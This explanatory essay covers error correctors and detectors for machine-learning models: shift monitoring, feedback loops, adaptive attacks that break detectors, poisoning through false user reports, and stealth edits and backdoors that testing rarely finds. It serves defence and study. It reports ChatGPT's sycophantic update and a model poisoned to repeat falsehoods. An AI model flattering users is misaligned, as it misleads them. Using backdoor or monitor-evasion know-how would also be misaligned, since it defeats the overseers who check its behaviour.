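Right answers often arrive late or never, but an error detector can still warn developers when errors increase. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) flag every input whose estimated error exceeds a threshold and track the share of flagged inputs over time. The system raises an alarm when a lower bound on this share exceeds an upper bound on the share of large errors in the calibration data, plus a tolerance. The lower bound stays valid however often someone checks it, so constant monitoring doesn't produce extra false alarms.

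On data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, the detector's estimates explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Its flags still caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of the flags were false. But the guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags don't become more common after the shift, which nobody can verify without labels. The tests also favoured the detector, because the researchers removed most of a group from the primary model's training data but, by their description, not from the detector's. The detector could therefore learn about the inputs that later became common.

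Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement between versions of a model instead. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer has a range of plausible weights instead of fixed ones.
2. For a batch of ordinary inputs, draw many random versions of the predictions and find the one that disagrees most with the classifier's usual answers. Record its share of disagreements, and repeat this for many batches.
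3. For a batch of new inputs, calculate the same share and raise an alarm if it is higher than in 90% of the ordinary batches.

The table shows how often D3M detected shifts that were known to make the classifier worse:

| New inputs | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar images | 40% | 45% | 74% |
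| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for heart patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points even for batches of 50. D3M also rarely raised unnecessary alarms in a test on hospital records, where a model trained on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days stayed about as accurate in later years. It did raise alarms when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 became less accurate on other age groups.

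A method that examines only the inputs cannot detect a change in the answers alone. If the same orders arrive on the same wet evenings but vans now deliver them, every statistic calculated from the inputs stays the same, and only new delivery times can reveal the change.

### Updates, feedback and conflicts

An update to the primary model can make a corrector stale, because the residuals depend on that model's predictions. Suppose the platform adds rainfall to its forecasting model, which now correctly predicts 40 minutes on a wet evening instead of 30. The old corrector still adds ten minutes, so the customer sees a forecast of 50. Developers should therefore switch the corrector off at each update and refit it. They can often reuse the old log by running the new model on the stored inputs, provided the new model didn't train on those cases. A probe may need refitting even if the model's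 answers hardly change, because an update can alter the model's hidden states.

Corrections also alter the data that developers collect later. Suppose a corrector raises a delivery forecast from 30 minutes to 40, and the log records only the corrected forecast. A 40-minute delivery then shows no error, and a new corrector trained on that log learns to add nothing. When it replaces the old one, the ten-minute error returns. The log should contain both the original and the corrected output. Withholding outputs can also leave data missing. If a bank rejects every loan application that its detector flags, it never finds out which of those applicants would have repaid. Approving a small random share of them would provide some evidence.

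This feedback is much faster inside a running simulation. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022) reports that adding wind corrections caused temperature errors that grew quickly within the first seven days and eventually made the simulation unstable. The researchers hoped to use novelty detection to stop corrections from pushing the model ever further from its training data, and Sanford and colleagues then tested this idea.

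Correctors fitted separately can correct the same error twice. Suppose rain delays orders by ten minutes, Fridays have no effect themselves, and it rained on 80% of the Fridays in the log. A rain corrector learns to add ten minutes, and a Friday corrector learns to add eight. Together they add 18 minutes on a wet Friday, and they add eight on a dry Friday, when there is no delay to correct. Developers can avoid this by fitting the Friday corrector to the errors that remain after the rain correction. Those errors average zero on Fridays, so the Friday corrector learns to add nothing. But each corrector then depends on the earlier ones, so changing one means refitting all the later ones.

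### Who checks the checker?

A third model could learn to predict the corrector's mistakes, but if it learns from the same log, it has the same gaps. It also helps less once the corrector has removed most of the learnable error, because mainly noise remains and each added model brings its own estimation error. The last model in the chain has to be checked against evidence that doesn't come from another model, such as a random sample of recent cases with known answers.

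A sample of this kind can show whether the corrector helps on average, but it reveals little about rare failures. If 300 random cases contain no serious failure, a developer can be 95% sure only that the rate is below 1%. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied a method that tries to estimate the risk of rarer failures by extrapolating from the inputs that come closest to causing one. They used real prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models they tested, the method underestimated this probability for the worst prompts. Extrapolation can fail even when the inputs haven't changed, if the sample happens to lack a rare kind of input.

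For average harm, a cap on corrections makes a simple stopping rule possible. For each sampled case, let D be the size of the corrected error minus the size of the original error. With a cap of c, D always lies between −c and c. If the corrector does no harm on average, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of D over n independent cases exceeds

c √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

to at most δ. With a cap of 10 minutes, 1,000 sampled deliveries a month and δ = 0.4%, the platform should stop the corrector if it made that month's forecasts worse by more than 1.05 minutes on average. Over twelve monthly tests, the chance of stopping a harmless corrector is at most 4.8%. The sample should be spread over many days to keep the cases close to independent.

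Amoukou and colleagues describe an earlier test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses known answers and allows a check after every case. The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can hide recent harm. If a corrector saves two minutes per order for ten months and then starts adding two minutes per order, the average takes another ten months to return to zero. Operators can reduce this delay by restarting the average regularly.

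A few further rules cover situations that this test can't:

- If too few answers arrive to run the test, return to the primary model's original output.
- If the share of inputs outside the log's range rises sharply, collect labels for them before correcting them.
- Add another corrector only if it improves the whole current system on fresh cases.
- If the corrections keep growing or start to conflict, retrain or replace the primary model.

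## Does a corrector make a system harder to attack?

A corrector can make some attacks harder, but by much less than its record on natural errors suggests, and it gives an attacker a second target. Natural errors occur whether or not the corrector can catch them, but an attacker searches for errors that the corrector misses, and one may be enough. Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to see.

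### Why the error rates can't be multiplied

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of natural images wrong and an error detector misses 10% of these errors. Undetected errors then occur on 0.5% of images. If an attacker submits 1,000 variants of an image, each with an independent 0.5% chance of producing an undetected error, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. An attacker who knows how both models work can search more efficiently.

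Adding detectors helps only if they miss different attacks. If a share γ of attacks gets past every detector, and each of k detectors independently misses a share q of the rest, the share that gets past all of them is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

The table compares detectors that each miss 10% of attacks. In the last column, half of those misses are attacks that get past every detector, so γ is 5%:

| Detectors | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if half the misses are shared |
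|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

*SAGE* (2026), which proposes safeguards for generative AI, uses a shared-failure term of this kind. It warns that detectors tend to fail together if they share training data, a base model or infrastructure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a request in transliterated Telugu. If the filter that checks requests can't parse it, the filter that checks answers probably can't either.

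Models can share weaknesses even when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so choosing a better model as the checker doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's.

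### The record of broken detectors

Unlike a fixed attack, an adaptive attack takes the defence into account. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the main re-evaluations. In 2017, researchers evaded all ten detectors they examined. Later studies broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and all thirteen in another group. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total number of broken defences at more than 50. It expects fewer such re-evaluations for language models because they take far more resources to run. The lack of a published break is therefore weaker evidence that a new defence works than it used to be.

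A model trained on another model's errors can look effective just because it recognises one attack. In *Residual Error*, Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict whether an image classifier was right. They reported that one network separated altered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they tested it on a single fixed attack.

The detailed results suggest that the network had learned little about the classifier's errors. For one classifier, the network correctly predicted whether the classifier was right on 92.6% of ordinary images and 70.1% of altered ones. The classifier got 93.0% of the ordinary images right and 70.0% of the altered ones wrong, so predicting "right" for every ordinary image and "wrong" for every altered one would have done about as well.

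*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most tests of agent defences still use fixed attacks, and that most published evaluations leave out the false-alarm rate. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but blocks 40% of legitimate actions would be impractical.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge a strong detection claim before anyone breaks the detector. Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε for an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance.

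Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects these images and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the system on the input, which may have been altered. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

Suppose the system is robust up to a distance of 10 and an attacker moves an image by 5. The new classifier searches within 5 of the altered image for an image that the system accepts. It always finds one, because the original image is in that range and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is within 10 of the original, where the system never gives a wrong label, so the new classifier's answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

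The search is far too slow for practical use with a neural network, but it needs no more training data. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε.

To apply the result, Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy that each published detector implied, using

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary errors).

One detector for CIFAR-10 implied 75% accuracy against changes up to a certain size. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then reach 75% against changes half that size, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Another paper claimed robustness to changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed such changes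 could turn one digit into another.

A claim this strong implies a breakthrough in classification, so it deserves the same scrutiny. It could still be true, because a slow but very robust classifier might exist. Detection may still be useful too. On CIFAR-10, a classifier provably protected 39% of images against changes of a given size, and a detector provably protected 37% against changes twice as large. The theorem requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks such as placing a sticker on a road sign. It also doesn't limit how well a detector can find natural errors.

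### Training a detector against its attacker

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far left an image classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it as a verifier. The verifier learned to recover the correct label from images altered to mislead both networks. In use, the system rejects the classifier's answer if the verifier gives that answer a probability below a threshold. At that threshold, the system rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

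They tested the verifier with attacks aimed at both networks. In training, no pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. A further test limited the total change to the image instead. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that each detector let through, including softmax confidence when an attack targeted it directly:

| Images | Softmax confidence, pixel limit | Verifier, pixel limit | Verifier, total limit |
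|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 100% | 51% | 38% |

Softmax confidence did worse than chance here. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.03, which means an altered image almost always received higher confidence than an ordinary one. The verifier did better because it was trained against attacks on itself. In one CIFAR-10 run, it let through 54% of attacks with that training and 99.8% without it.

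By Tramèr's formula, the CIFAR-10 results imply a robust accuracy of at least 30%. This is plausible, since the best classifier in his comparison reached 79% against changes half as large. The protection is still modest, because an attacker with five images has a 98.5% chance of getting at least one through if each attack has a 57% chance of passing and the results are independent. On two of the three datasets, changing the type of limit removed nearly all the protection.

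### More computation for each input

Tramèr doubted that extra computation could make models more robust, because nobody then knew how to use it for that purpose. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) later found that letting OpenAI's reasoning models think longer made many attacks on text less successful.

The benefit of extra reasoning is limited. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning lowered the success rate of one set of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. In the paper's own experiments, extra computation helped mainly models that were already fairly robust. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could read it. A corrector that reasons about each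 answer should therefore keep its reasoning private.

A mathematical result also supports computing after the input arrives. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task in which each question has many valid answers. Under standard types of cryptographic assumption, a defender that does extra computation on each question can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model within the stated limits. The task is artificial, and the defence is a separate calculation, not a model that reasons for longer. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply here because attackers may submit any input, not just slightly altered ones.

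*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of this work, compares detecting hostile inputs with answering them correctly. The two are equivalent for classification, but for one constructed generative task, a defender can answer hostile inputs correctly even though detecting them is impossible.

### False reports in the training log

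Correctors often learn from labels that users supply, so anyone who can submit reports can influence a corrector without access to either model. When a corrector divides its data into smaller groups, an attacker needs fewer false reports, and the damage is harder to see in the overall results. Suppose a delivery platform's corrector learns the average residual for each street, and the forecasts for one street are right on average over 20 honest reports. Five false reports of a 40-minute delay raise the street's average residual from zero to 200/25 = 8 minutes, so every later forecast for that street is eight minutes too high. In a log of 10,000 deliveries, the same reports move the overall average by only 0.02 minutes.

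Language models have a similar weakness. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that false feedback in 10% of 2,000 training examples taught a model to repeat false statements. Its score on a general benchmark fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Feedback from honest users can also mislead a corrector, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited this behaviour. A corrector trained on users' ratings may likewise learn to replace correct answers with agreeable ones.

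### Hidden patches

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, apply the idea behind the separation theorems, that a simple cut can isolate one known error, to small patches inside a language model. Each patch changes the response to one chosen prompt. They prove that the chance of a random prompt activating the patch is at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2),

where n measures how many dimensions the model's internal signals effectively fill. If n is 39, the limit is about one in a million.

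A patch that repairs a known error will therefore hardly ever affect anything else. But the theorem also holds when the new response is wrong. Someone with access to the model's weights could add a patch that causes an error, and ordinary testing would be just as unlikely to activate it. If a random prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of activating the patch, 10,000 random test prompts have about a 1% chance of finding it. Sutton and colleagues inserted thousands of repairs, one at a time, into three language models. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompts in the test data activated them.

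Some hidden changes may be impossible to find even with full access to the model. Quanta Magazine (2023) reports a proof that, for relatively simple models, an attacker can hide a backdoor as securely as modern encryption hides a message. Developers therefore need to control who can change a corrector's weights and compare the running version with an approved copy. If the approved copy is clean, comparing the files reveals an unauthorised change even when no test prompt does.

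### Protecting the corrector

The first safeguard is to check where labels come from. The platform could verify a random sample of reports against couriers' location data and limit how much any one account can contribute. It could also use the median residual for each street instead of the average. If the 20 honest residuals lie close to zero, five extreme reports hardly move the median.

A developer can sometimes calculate in advance a guaranteed limit on the damage false data could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops such limits for data that arrives over time and tests them on human ratings of language model answers. The test used a linear model, so the result is only limited evidence for correctors built from large neural networks.

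Held-out tests can stop a harmful patch before it is deployed, as in bias bounties, but only if the test labels come from a trusted source. If false reports enter both the training log and the test set, a corrector that learns them will score well on the test. The test also has to measure the right kind of harm. Before OpenAI released its update, its offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway.

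Limiting how a corrector can change outputs reduces the damage from an attack even when nobody has detected it. Capping corrections at four minutes would halve the damage from the false street reports. A corrector that can only withhold answers can't introduce a new wrong answer, although an attacker could still make it withhold correct ones. Developers should enforce such limits in separate code, because a hidden patch inside the corrector could otherwise bypass them.

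These limits can also remove the corrector's benefit. A medical corrector that may change "benign" to "malignant" but never the reverse can't hide a cancer that the primary model found. But in the skin-lesion tests by Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, the whole gain came from removing false alarms, which this rule would forbid.

Finally, the log should record every patch, the reports behind it, and the original and corrected outputs. Developers can then remove false reports, refit the corrector and find the users the corrector affected. Sutton and colleagues put their patches in a separate block, where they can be deleted one at a time. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. An operator with a separate corrector can switch it off and return to the primary model's output while investigating,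 but this doesn't undo decisions people have already made using the corrupted answers.
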